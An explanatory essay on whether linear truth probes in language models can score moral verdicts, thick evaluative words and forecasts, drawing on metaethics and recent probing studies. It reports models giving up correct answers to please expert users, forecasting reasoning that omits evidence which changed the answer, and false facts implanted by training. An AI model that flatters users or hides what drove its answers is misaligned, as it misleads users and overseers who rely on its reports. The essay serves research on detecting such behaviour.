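- If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
- So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Someone who sees nothing wrong with lying can still accept the second premise, so the words "lying is wrong" don't express disapproval there. The argument is plainly valid, but it shouldn't be if those words do express disapproval in the first premise, because their meaning would then change between the premises, as in an argument that switches between two meanings of "bank".

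Simon Blackburn replied that the second premise expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying but not of getting your brother to lie. Anyone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion has the combination they disapprove of. Critics answered that this is hypocrisy, a moral failing, whereas rejecting the conclusion of a valid argument while accepting its premises is a logical mistake.

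Allan Gibbard gave expressivists a logic closer to the ordinary one. He evaluates each statement at pairs (w, n), where w is a complete way the world might be and n is a complete set of norms. Let L be the set of pairs whose norms forbid lying, and B the set whose norms forbid getting your brother to lie. The first premise, "lying is wrong", holds at every pair in L. The second, "if lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong", holds at every pair outside L or inside B. Both premises hold only at pairs in both L and B. The conclusion, "getting your brother to lie is wrong", holds at all of those pairs, so the argument is valid.

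But expressivists must still say what state of mind a negated moral claim expresses. Nicholas Unwin pointed out that "Ann thinks lying is wrong" has three places for a "not":

- Ann doesn't think lying is wrong.
- Ann thinks lying is not wrong.
- Ann thinks not lying is wrong.

"Ann disapproves of lying" can be negated in only two ways. Ann may not disapprove of lying, or she may disapprove of not lying. Neither is the same as thinking that lying is not wrong. Expressivists can add another attitude, such as tolerance, but then they have to explain why tolerating lying is inconsistent with disapproving of it. This problem matters for probing because datasets of moral verdicts depend on sentences such as "This is not wrong".

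A different reply uses minimalism about truth, the view that "'Lying is wrong' is true" means no more than "Lying is wrong". An expressivist who disapproves of lying can then call the sentence true, and say that Geach's argument never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. James Dreier objected with the example of an invented word, "hiyo", where saying "Bob is hiyo" is a way of greeting Bob. We can declare that "hiyo" is an adjective and that "Bob is hiyo" is true whenever Bob is hiyo, but we still don't know what "If Bob is hiyo, then it will rain" means. Minimalism lets expressivists use the word "true", but they still need an account like Gibbard's of what moral sentences mean inside larger ones.

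| View | Correct label for "Lying is wrong" | The most a probe could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | True or false, depending on the moral facts | The model's best estimate of those facts |
| Error theory | False | That nothing is wrong, so every such claim should score low |
| Relativism | True or false for a stated moral code | What that code forbids |
| Ayer's expressivism | Neither | The attitude that the text expresses |
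| Expressivism with minimal truth | Whatever the labeller's own moral view supports | Whether a claim fits that moral view |

Even if realism is correct, a researcher who wants to test a probe needs labels, and these have to come from somebody's moral judgement.

### Five kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues tested moral verdicts alongside other kinds of statement:

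- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- **Ethical:** verdicts on actions such as "I told the jury the correct information."

Ying and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, half true and half false, and removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. For the ethical set, they took 4,000 scenarios of under 100 characters from the commonsense morality section of a benchmark called ETHICS. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS to test whether models can predict widespread moral judgements.

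For the first four kinds of statement, a user asked for a fact and the assistant replied with the statement. For ethical statements, the user described an action and the assistant replied "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The probes were logistic regressions on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four, so probes trained on facts could rank moral verdicts, and vice versa. These results may be slightly inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe that gave the best average transfer between kinds.

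Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed to transfer to cases where the model lied to please a user. To create these cases, Ying and colleagues asked science and maths questions without any context, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They collected the cases in which the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. The probes scored only about 0.55 at separating these replies from honest ones, close to guessing.

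Chat training seems to contribute to this failure. With slightly different settings, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds reached 0.74 on the same task in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

A probe trained on all the domains together, including the lies told to please a user, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions all worked across domains. After removing the directions that several domains shared, they still found others that separated true from false in one domain but were near chance elsewhere.

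Other truth directions were shared by some domains but not all. When Ying and colleagues erased the information that separated true from false in one domain, probes trained on a second domain often kept working on a third but failed on a fourth. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, which would explain why some studies find a universal truth direction and others find a different one for each task.

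### Do models represent moral truth as they do facts?

The success of joint training is only weak evidence that a model represents "Lying to a jury is wrong" as true in the same way as "Paris is in France". Suppose activations had only two numbers, with true and false factual claims at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and correct and incorrect moral verdicts at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on both would learn the direction (1, 1) and classify everything correctly, even though the activations have no feature common to both kinds of claim. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones. When they added the general direction to a smaller Llama model's activations, the model became slightly worse at favouring correct answers to factual questions, while most of the specific directions made it better.

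Transfer without joint training is better evidence. In the two-number example, a probe trained only on facts would learn the weights (1, 0) and give every moral verdict the same score. The real probes did transfer, so facts and moral verdicts must share something that the probes detect.

With this design, a linear probe also couldn't succeed by reading only the model's approval of the action and the wording of the reply, provided that both replies follow both kinds of action. Let a be 1 for an acceptable action and −1 for an unacceptable one, and let r be 1 for "This is not wrong" and −1 for "This is wrong". A reply is correct when a × r = 1, and no weighted sum of a and r separates correct replies from incorrect ones. For the probe to succeed, the model must already have computed whether the reply fits the action.

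The probe therefore probably detects something like "this verdict fits this action". A verdict could fit because it is morally true, because most people would give it, or because the assistant normally would. Nearly everyone agrees about the ETHICS items, so they can't be used to tell these possibilities apart. Relying on agreed answers is common. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' moral competence in *Beyond Verdicts*. Of these, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, and only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. They argue that many moral questions have no single correct answer because reasonable people disagree about them.

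Other work on ETHICS makes a single direction for moral truth look less likely. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained separate probes on the dataset's five sections, using six models including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes' confidence stayed high even when they failed. In that Llama model, a probe trained on commonsense morality was only 51% accurate on questions of justice, which is about chance, and one trained on duties was 67% accurate on questions of virtue.

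If moral truth were a single property, it would be odd for it to connect commonsense verdicts to facts about triangles but not to verdicts about fairness. The difference may be partly due to Xu and colleagues turning every scenario into a choice between two options and using a later layer. Their probes also seem to have learned a good deal about the benchmark's format. In their tests, rewording a scenario without changing its meaning often changed a probe's prediction, and pushing activations along the probes' directions made the model favour option A or option B without making its moral choices more accurate.

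### Immoral or incorrect?

"This is wrong" can mean "This is immoral" or "This is incorrect". A probe trained on factual errors might respond to the second meaning, which would help it transfer to moral verdicts even if the model represented moral and factual truth quite differently. This ambiguity can't explain all of the probes' success, because many immoral actions involve nothing inaccurate.

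Most test items don't separate the two meanings, since lying to a jury is both immoral and inaccurate. A better test would include all four combinations:

| | Acceptable | Immoral |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | "I told the jury the correct information." | "I told the gang exactly where the witness lives." |
| **Inaccurate** | "I wrote 7 × 8 = 54 on my practice sheet." | "I told the jury the incorrect information." |

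If the probe's score tracks the moral meaning of "This is wrong", the reply should score high for the gang and low for the practice sheet. If it tracks the meaning "incorrect", the scores should be reversed. To remove the ambiguity, researchers could also replace the replies with "This is morally unacceptable" and "This is morally acceptable" and check whether factual probes still transfer.

Models sometimes confuse one kind of badness with another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences by combining 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. For the small model Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46, mainly because immoral content lowered its grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave an error-free sentence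 about abandoning one's children at a rest stop a grammar rating of −3.77.

In a second set of sentences, the same model's estimates of an object's worth followed the morality of the action described nearby (0.73) much more closely than the object's real price (0.24). When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in models' activations, ratings of both grammar and price became more accurate. The commercial models they tested didn't confuse morality with grammar, though several confused it with price. These experiments didn't use truth probes, but they show that a model's judgement about one kind of correctness can depend on another.

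### Approval in general

A probe might also detect a general sense that something is good or bad. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for parts of a model that handle only moral judgement. Using 73 pairs of moral phrases, they identified ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) in each of 14 models that affected its answers more on these pairs than on neutral ones. To test these heads, they wrote new pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed by a non-moral standard, such as trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion, or verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it. Five people who didn't know the purpose of each pair rated them, and the team kept 227 pairs.

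A head's effect is how far the answer moved when the model ran on the worse phrase with that head's output replaced by its output for the better phrase. The ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on the new moral pairs as on pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07.

Liga and colleagues also tested the ten heads on 400 scenarios from ETHICS. Removing them reduced the difference between models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The models therefore seem to judge ETHICS items largely with components they also use for badly cut hedges. They also represent which standard applies, since they could identify it for 81% to 92% of the prompts, but that information had only a small effect on their moral verdicts.

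The shared components mean that a probe trained on ETHICS could be detecting a general evaluation. They don't show that the verdicts are untrue, since a verdict on hedges may also be true. One check is to train a probe on moral verdicts and then test it on unpleasant truths, such as "Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year", and pleasant falsehoods, such as "Nobody dies of malaria any more". If the falsehoods score higher, the probe is responding to how welcome a statement is.

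Another check draws on Geach's argument. "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" contains the words "lying is wrong" but doesn't condemn lying. A researcher could have the model play a con man who sees no harm in lying. If the probe tracks what the con man would accept, the score for "Lying is wrong" should fall while the score for the conditional stays high. If both scores fall, the probe is probably detecting expressions of disapproval wherever they occur.

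### Whose agreement?

It is harder to rule out that a probe tracks the expected reply. The failure on lies that please a user suggests that a model's response to what others want can disrupt a truth probe, and this may be especially likely on moral questions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) pushed nine models towards or away from the benchmark answer. On factual questions, the models complied more often when pushed towards the benchmark answer (40.2%) than away from it (31.8%). On moral questions, the two rates were almost identical, at 36.8% and 37.1%. More capable models distinguished better between the two kinds of pressure on factual questions, but not on moral ones.

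Ying and colleagues tested lies that please the user only in science and maths. A moral version of the test would take items on which nearly everyone agrees and add a user who says "I'm a professor of ethics, and I think this was fine". The user's opinion doesn't change what happened, so a large change in score would suggest that the probe detects which reply the user wants to hear.

To test whether a probe tracks majority opinion, researchers could choose actions that 95%, 75% and 50% of people condemn and see whether the probe's scores follow these percentages. But a realist might treat widespread condemnation as evidence that an action is wrong, so a model's credence in a moral fact could follow the percentages too. A better test would keep the action the same and change only the opinion described in the text, for example by adding that 90% of people in the town think it's fine. A realist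 would expect this to make little difference to the verdict on most serious wrongs, but a relativist might expect the verdict to change with the town's moral code. So even this test can't separate truth from local opinion without an assumption about what moral truth is.

Historical views offer a partial test. On factual claims, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found separate directions for what people of an era believed and what is true, and researchers could repeat the comparison with past defences of slavery. A low score for those defences would show that the probe doesn't follow the opinion of the time, but it wouldn't show whether the probe follows moral truth or present-day opinion.

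### Probes that find moral content

Some moral probes detect whether a sentence has moral content, not whether what it describes is right or wrong. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length and topic. Each probe covered one concern from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. In the small model OLMo-2 1B, each probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer. The test sets had only 16 sentences each, so a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

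These probes would detect moral content in both "Stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is fine". They show that a model represents whether a statement is about morality, but not which of the two statements it represents as true.

The main result is that the six moral directions share something but are mostly distinct. Their average similarity was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Six comparable probes for non-moral properties, such as tense, topic and grammaticality, averaged 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that what the moral directions share could be emotional charge, because moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, but didn't test this by comparing emotional but non-moral sentences, perhaps about a lost dog or a lottery win, with calm ones on the same subjects.

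In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas that set two concerns against each other, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The directions of the two concerns accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model represents the conflict itself instead of a settled judgement. But the probes only separated dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they couldn't have revealed a judgement even if there was one.

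Finer moral distinctions may be harder for probes to detect. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how people sort text into ten moral categories. The best model's activations accounted for at most 26% of the variation in people's responses, a much weaker result than the near-perfect separation of moral from neutral text.

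### Harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) came closer to testing moral verdicts. They applied contrast-consistent search, which needs no true/false labels, to pairs such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They presented each statement once with "Yes" after it and once with "No", and trained the probe on all four versions.

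One of their measures, the contradiction index, shows whether the probe accepts or rejects both statements in a pair:

CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ are those of the harmful one. If s⁺ is 0.92, s⁻ is 0.08, h⁺ is 0.11 and h⁻ is 0.89, the index is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89, or about 0.17, which indicates little contradiction. If every score is 0.5, the index is 0.5.

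Swapping the safe and harmful scores leaves the index unchanged. A model that consistently accepted every harmful stereotype would therefore look as coherent as one that rejected them all. To tell the two models apart, Sadiekh and colleagues also measured how accurately the scores separated safe statements from harmful ones, a measurement that requires labels.

Among 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, the larger ones separated the statements more accurately and the instruction-tuned ones more consistently. As a control, the team replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This made the results worse in models that had separated the statements well, which suggests that their probes depended on the meaning of "not" and didn't just detect an extra word.

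Harm and falsehood overlap in such pairs, because many harmful stereotypes are also factually false. Statements that separate the two would make a better test. "Some people have died from vaccine side effects" is true but could discourage vaccination, while "No vaccine has ever harmed anyone" is reassuring but false. A truth probe should score the first statement higher, and a probe for safe-sounding statements should score the second higher.

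### "The policy was cruel"

"Women are too emotional to lead" combines a claim about how women behave with a judgement about how leaders should behave. Single words such as "cruel", "generous" and "cowardly" also describe and evaluate at once. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "wrong" and "good".

Suppose a government cuts heating subsidies, and newspapers report that 10,000 families went without heating. Two people might disagree about whether the policy was cruel because one of them doubts the reports. They might accept the reports but disagree about whether the savings justified the hardship. Or they might agree on both points but disagree about how harsh a policy must be to count as cruel. A truth probe's single score for "The policy was cruel" doesn't separate these disagreements.

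R. M. Hare and others thought that we can split a thick word into a description and an evaluation. To call a policy cruel would be to say, roughly, that it knowingly caused suffering and that it was bad for that reason. If the score were a credence, it would then be

P(cruel) = P(description) × P(evaluation, given the description)

A score of 0.5 could come from 0.5 × 1, where the facts are uncertain but, if true, would clearly justify the word, or from 1 × 0.5, where the facts are certain but the evaluation is in doubt. A researcher could separate the two by also scoring a plain statement of the facts, such as "Ministers knew that the cuts would leave families without heating".

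Williams and John McDowell doubted that "cruel" can be split into a neutral description and a condemnation. The description "knowingly causes suffering", for example, also covers a dentist treating a painful tooth, and it leaves out cruelty through neglect. They argued that nobody could predict which new cases count as cruel without understanding why people condemn cruelty, so no neutral description covers the same cases. A language model that applied "cruel" correctly to new cases wouldn't refute them, because it would have learned the word from people who do understand this.

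Pekka Väyrynen offers a third account, on which "cruel" usually conveys a bad opinion of something, but that opinion isn't part of the word's meaning. "The policy was cruel" could then be true even if the policy was justified. On Hare's account it couldn't be, so the two accounts lead to different labels for the same policy even when everyone agrees on the facts and the moral questions.

People can also reject a thick word. When a lawyer asked Oscar Wilde in court whether a story was blasphemous, he answered that the word wasn't one of his. A dataset with only two labels can't record that answer, because labelling "The story was blasphemous" true would accept the idea of blasphemy, and labelling it false might suggest that the story was pious.

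Researchers can measure how much a probe's score depends on the facts and how much on the evaluation. They could put a short report before "The policy was cruel" and vary whether it says that families lost their heating or kept it. They could then keep the report fixed and give the model the persona of a supporter or an opponent of the minister responsible. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the families keep their heating but barely differs between the personas, the probe is responding mainly to the reported facts. If the score also falls to 0.2 for a supporter who accepts that the families lost their heating, a reader can't tell from a low score alone whether the families kept their heating or the persona approved of the policy.

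## What can a probe say about a forecast?

Researchers can check a probe's scores for forecasts by waiting for the outcome, such as whether Bitcoin's price has gone up in 30 days. They can't do this for borderline statements or for moral claims, such as whether a policy was cruel, on which people may never agree. With forecasts, researchers still have to decide what the probe should report before the outcome is known.

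### Is there already a fact about tomorrow's sea battle?

Philosophers call a statement about an event that may or may not happen a future contingent. Aristotle's example was "There will be a sea battle tomorrow." His argument, in the version given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, runs roughly as follows:

- The statement is either true or false today.
- If it is true today, the battle is bound to happen.
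- If it is false today, the battle can't happen.
- So the battle is either bound to happen or impossible.

The same reasoning applies to every future event, so nobody could ever prevent anything. On the usual reading, Aristotle avoided this conclusion by rejecting the first premise, while accepting that a battle either will or will not happen.

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave future contingents a third truth value, "indeterminate". Under his rules, an "or" statement is indeterminate if both its parts are. The statement "There will be a sea battle tomorrow or there won't" is therefore indeterminate, although it seems certain.

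Richmond Thomason avoided this by applying supervaluations, the method Fine uses for vague words, to possible futures. A statement is true if it holds in every possible future, false if it holds in none, and otherwise neither. "Battle or no battle" holds in all of them, so it is true. MacFarlane raises a difficulty for this theory in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*. In his example, Jake predicts a battle for the next day, and during the battle Sally tells him his assertion turned out to be true. Sally seems to be right, but on Thomason's theory Jake's assertion was neither true nor false when he made it.

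MacFarlane's solution is that the truth of an assertion depends on when someone assesses it. Jake's assertion is neither true nor false when assessed on the day he makes it, but true when assessed during the battle. MacFarlane then has to explain why people may properly assert "The sun will rise tomorrow" if it isn't yet true, a problem that Łukasiewicz and Thomason also face.

Philosophers who follow the medieval thinker William of Ockham keep the first premise. They hold that one of the possible futures is the actual one, and that Jake's assertion is true if that future contains a battle, even though the battle didn't have to happen. MacFarlane objects that if one future is already marked out as actual, the others aren't really possible.

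Of these views, only Ockham's makes "true" or "false" the correct label today, and nobody can know which of the two is correct until tomorrow. On MacFarlane's view the correct label changes, so a dataset would have to record when someone assessed each statement.

### Why a probability makes sense on every view

*Credible Futures* (Iacona and Iaquinto, 2021) defines the credibility of a forecast as the total weight of the possible futures in which it holds. Each future is weighted by how likely it is, and the weights add up to 1. If there are ten equally likely futures and you have breakfast tomorrow in nine of them, "I will have breakfast tomorrow" has a credibility of 0.9. The calculation uses only what happens within each future, so Łukasiewicz, Thomason, MacFarlane and Ockham can all accept it. Iacona and Iaquinto prove that credibility obeys the laws of probability.

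A forecast's credibility also depends on when it is made. If the chance of rain on Wednesday is 50% on Monday and 90% on Tuesday, and it does rain, then a forecast of rain made on either day was right, but Tuesday's was more credible. A probe's score can reflect only the evidence in the model's training text and prompt, so a score for an election forecast means little without the date of that evidence.

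Williams (2008) argues in *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* that if future contingents are indeterminate, the indeterminacy can't consist in their being neither true nor false. Suppose a statement has the value 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise, and we want our credence to be as close as possible to that value. If we are certain that "The coin will land heads" is neither true nor false, its value is 0, so our credence should be 0. The same goes for tails. A bet on either side would then seem worthless, which is absurd. Williams doesn't think the argument is as strong for vague words, because a man who is borderline tall has no known chance of being tall that our credence ought to match.

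Cariani and Santorio, in *Selection Function Semantics for Will*, also start from the fact that a credence of 1/2 in "The coin will land tails" is reasonable. They point out that theories on which "will" means "in every open future" wrongly make that credence zero. The practical answer for a probe is to report the probability that the event will happen, rather than the probability that the statement is already true. The training and test labels are then the eventual outcomes.

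Łukasiewicz himself later came close to equating truth values with probabilities. According to *The logic of the future in quantum theory* (2014), he came to prefer truth values anywhere between 0 and 1 and asked how they were related to probabilities. Logicians hesitated to equate them because the probabilities of two statements don't determine the probability of their compound, the same problem that "tall and not tall" raises for degrees of truth.

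### Scoring the forecasts

Once the outcomes are in, researchers can measure how good the probabilities were. Expected calibration error compares scores with frequencies. Researchers sort the forecasts into groups, or bins, with similar scores and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |frequency in bin b − mean score in bin b|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in the bin and N is the total. The Brier score is the average squared distance between each score p and its outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

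Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. A probe that always returns 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose two probes score the same ten questions and lean the same way on each. The bold probe returns 0.95 for five events and 0.05 for the other five, while the cautious probe returns 0.7 and 0.3. Four of the five events with high scores happen, and so do two of the five with low scores, so each probe leans the right way seven times. Their Brier scores are

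- bold: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.27
- cautious: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

The bold probe does worse than one that always returns 0.5, because each of its three mistakes has a squared error of 0.90. Its calibration error is also larger. Its high scores are off by 0.15 (0.95 against a frequency of 0.8) and its low scores by 0.35 (0.05 against 0.4), an average of 0.25.

The result changes if all five high-scoring events and one low-scoring event happen, so that both probes lean the right way nine times.

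| | Bold probe (0.95 or 0.05) | Cautious probe (0.7 or 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven right: calibration error | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Seven right: Brier score | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Nine right: calibration error | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Nine right: Brier score | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The two probes have the same AUROC in both cases because they rank the events in the same order. Ten questions are far too few for a real test, since changing two outcomes was enough to reverse the result.

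### Probes that predict whether a forecast will be right

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on resolved forecasting questions. They work at Goodfire and Eternis, two companies with an interest in showing that the method works. Their main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Eternis built from the open model Qwen3-8B with further training that rewarded good forecasts. Goodfire's AI research platform, Silico, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the team reviewed the results.

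The questions come from OpenForesight, a public dataset with about 52,000 training questions. Most prompts include five news articles, and the model has to give a short answer instead of choosing yes or no. One question asks which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and states how likely the answer is to be correct. Another language model then compares the answer with what happened. The main test used 302 questions, with ten attempts each.

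Most truth probes read one token, but these probes combine the activations of many tokens in one of three ways:

- **Mean pooling** takes the plain average.
- **Attention pooling** takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight.
- **Covariance pooling** records which features tend to be high or low together.

Covariance pooling can find patterns that averages miss. Suppose each activation has two numbers. One text has tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts average (0, 0), but the product of the two numbers is always 1 in the first text and −1 in the second. Sarfati and colleagues tried every layer and several points in the reasoning, and chose a covariance probe applied to layer 21 of 36 late in the reasoning.

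This probe separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the model's stated confidence did, both with an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right 44% of the time. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differed from the training questions, the probe's calibration error rose to 0.140, still below the 0.178 for stated confidence.

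The method also worked on two models that had no special training for these questions.

| | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, probe | 0.054 | 0.102 |
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.287 | 0.255 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.669 | 0.691 |

The reasoning that these probes read sometimes contained a draft answer or a stated probability. When Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe still ranked answers better than stated confidence did for GLM-4.5-Air, but the advantage was no longer statistically clear for GLM-4.7-Flash.

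The calibration comparison favoured the probes, because they learned from thousands of resolved questions while the model's stated confidence was not corrected. Those outcomes could also be used to correct the stated confidence. For example, if answers given a confidence of 0.93 are right 70% of the time, 0.93 can be replaced with 0.70. When Sarfati and colleagues made this kind of correction for a model trained to state its confidence in answers to maths problems, the corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The same correction might remove much of the probe's advantage for Eternis-Forecaster, whose stated confidence ranked answers as well as the probe did.

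### Removing and inserting evidence

Sarfati and colleagues next tested whether the model's written reasoning reflects the evidence behind its forecast. They removed one news article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of these, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between repeated runs.

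They also inserted a misleading article, written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, into 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it in 81.2% of them. It mentioned the article but resisted it in 14.7%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning it in 2.5%.

A probe at layer 20 followed these changes better than the reasoning did. Its score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases across both tests, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where removing an article had left the reasoning unchanged. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which seems too strong. A model may leave an influence out of its reasoning without having represented it, and a user could already see that the stated probability had moved. The result shows that the probe's score responds to evidence that the reasoning omits. It also suggests that an article that misleads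 the model will usually mislead the probe, because the score and the stated probability tend to move together.

### How much is settled before the reasoning starts

Sarfati and colleagues tested what reasoning contributes by making the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately. The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning 67% of the time on the main test questions, and 64% and 56% of the time on two sets of Al Jazeera questions. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and ended at the same wrong answer in 72%.

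"Largely fixed" is a fair description of the confidence, but less so of the answers, since a third or more of them changed. The team used this finding to cut the generated text by 30% to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy, by having the model reason only when its immediate answers were spread over several candidates.

### The right answer or a true statement?

Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes on the model's own attempts at resolved questions, to estimate whether the model's answer will prove correct. These are not truth probes like Marks and Tegmark's, which were trained on statements about cities and translations and give a score for a statement.

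Suppose someone asks who will win an election with five candidates, the model answers "García", and the probe returns 0.4. If the probe is calibrated, answers with this score are right about 40% of the time. The score doesn't give the probability that López will win, because the remaining 0.6 covers the other four candidates. A score for one answer gives the probability of another only when the question is yes-or-no. For example, if the model answers "no" and the probe returns 0.8, the event has a probability of 0.2.

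A correctness probe can also do well without representing anything about the particular answer. Probes that used only the prompt, before any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The prompt is identical for all ten attempts at a question, so these probes can only distinguish easy questions from hard ones, not right attempts from wrong ones at the same question. The chosen probe used much more text and also reached about 0.76. Much of what it detects may therefore be how answerable a question is.

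Questions are easier when the news articles in the prompt contain the answer. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't. Few prompts contained the answer, so this can't explain everything the probe detects. But a probe that recognises such prompts is measuring how much relevant information the model was given, and its score may be little help in judging forecasts about a war or a market crash that no article predicted.

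### Truth probes on events after training

A literature search found no study that trained a truth probe on plain facts, as is usual, and then tested it on statements about the future. Some related results show what might go wrong.

Forecasts require a model to weigh evidence, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions from simple tasks fail on harder ones. Even if a direction transfers, its scores may not be probabilities. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a truth probe trained on plain text still separated true from false statements in a chat format, but all its scores shifted. The study therefore reported differences between scores instead of their absolute values. A forecast depends on the absolute value, so a score of 0.7 can't be read as a 70% chance if a change of format alone could have made it 0.4.

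The closest test involves events that happened after a model's training data ends. *Believe It or Not* implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, some of them about such events, including a claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. But these claims describe past events, and the model had been trained on thousands of invented documents supporting them, so the study's probes weren't scoring forecasts.

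The real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were newsworthy and often surprising, so the false versions in which they didn't happen tended to look more plausible. Even before the training, the model's answers often agreed with the false versions. A truth probe that tracked plausibility could do worse than chance on such a set without being a bad forecaster, because researchers had picked surprising events after they happened. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the questions before anyone knows the outcomes.

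Probes can also detect time instead of truth. MATS, a research programme in AI safety, describes probes that distinguished past events from future ones with 90% accuracy. *Fresh in memory* trained a small Llama model on six similar datasets in sequence and found that probes could distinguish early material from late about 90% of the time. If researchers trained a probe on real recent events and invented ones, it might learn to recognise what the model had read recently. It would then fail on events after the training data ends, because the model hasn't read about any of them.

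A simple, direct test would be to write pairs such as "García will win the election" and "García will not win the election", score both statements with a probe trained on plain facts, and compare the scores with the eventual outcomes. If the probe reports probabilities, the two scores in each pair should add up to 1. Statements about fair coin tosses would provide a check, since they should score 0.5 regardless of what the model has learned.

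While the questions are open, researchers could compare the probe's scores with prices on prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay 100 cents if an event happens. A price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses such prices as a stand-in for unknown true probabilities. If the model had read the prices or news reports based on them, a close match wouldn't show that the probe forecasts well on its own.

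### When the outcome leaks

A probe that gives a high score to last year's election winner may be reading the model's memory of the result. To test forecasting, researchers need events that happened after the model's training data ends, including any fine-tuning data. The safest method is to record the forecasts and wait for the outcomes. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, generated 150 forecasts in February 2024 and checked them in October. Their system, which used the probabilities of output words rather than activations, had a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 test forecasts. Asking the same model, GPT-4o, directly gave a score of 0.236, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

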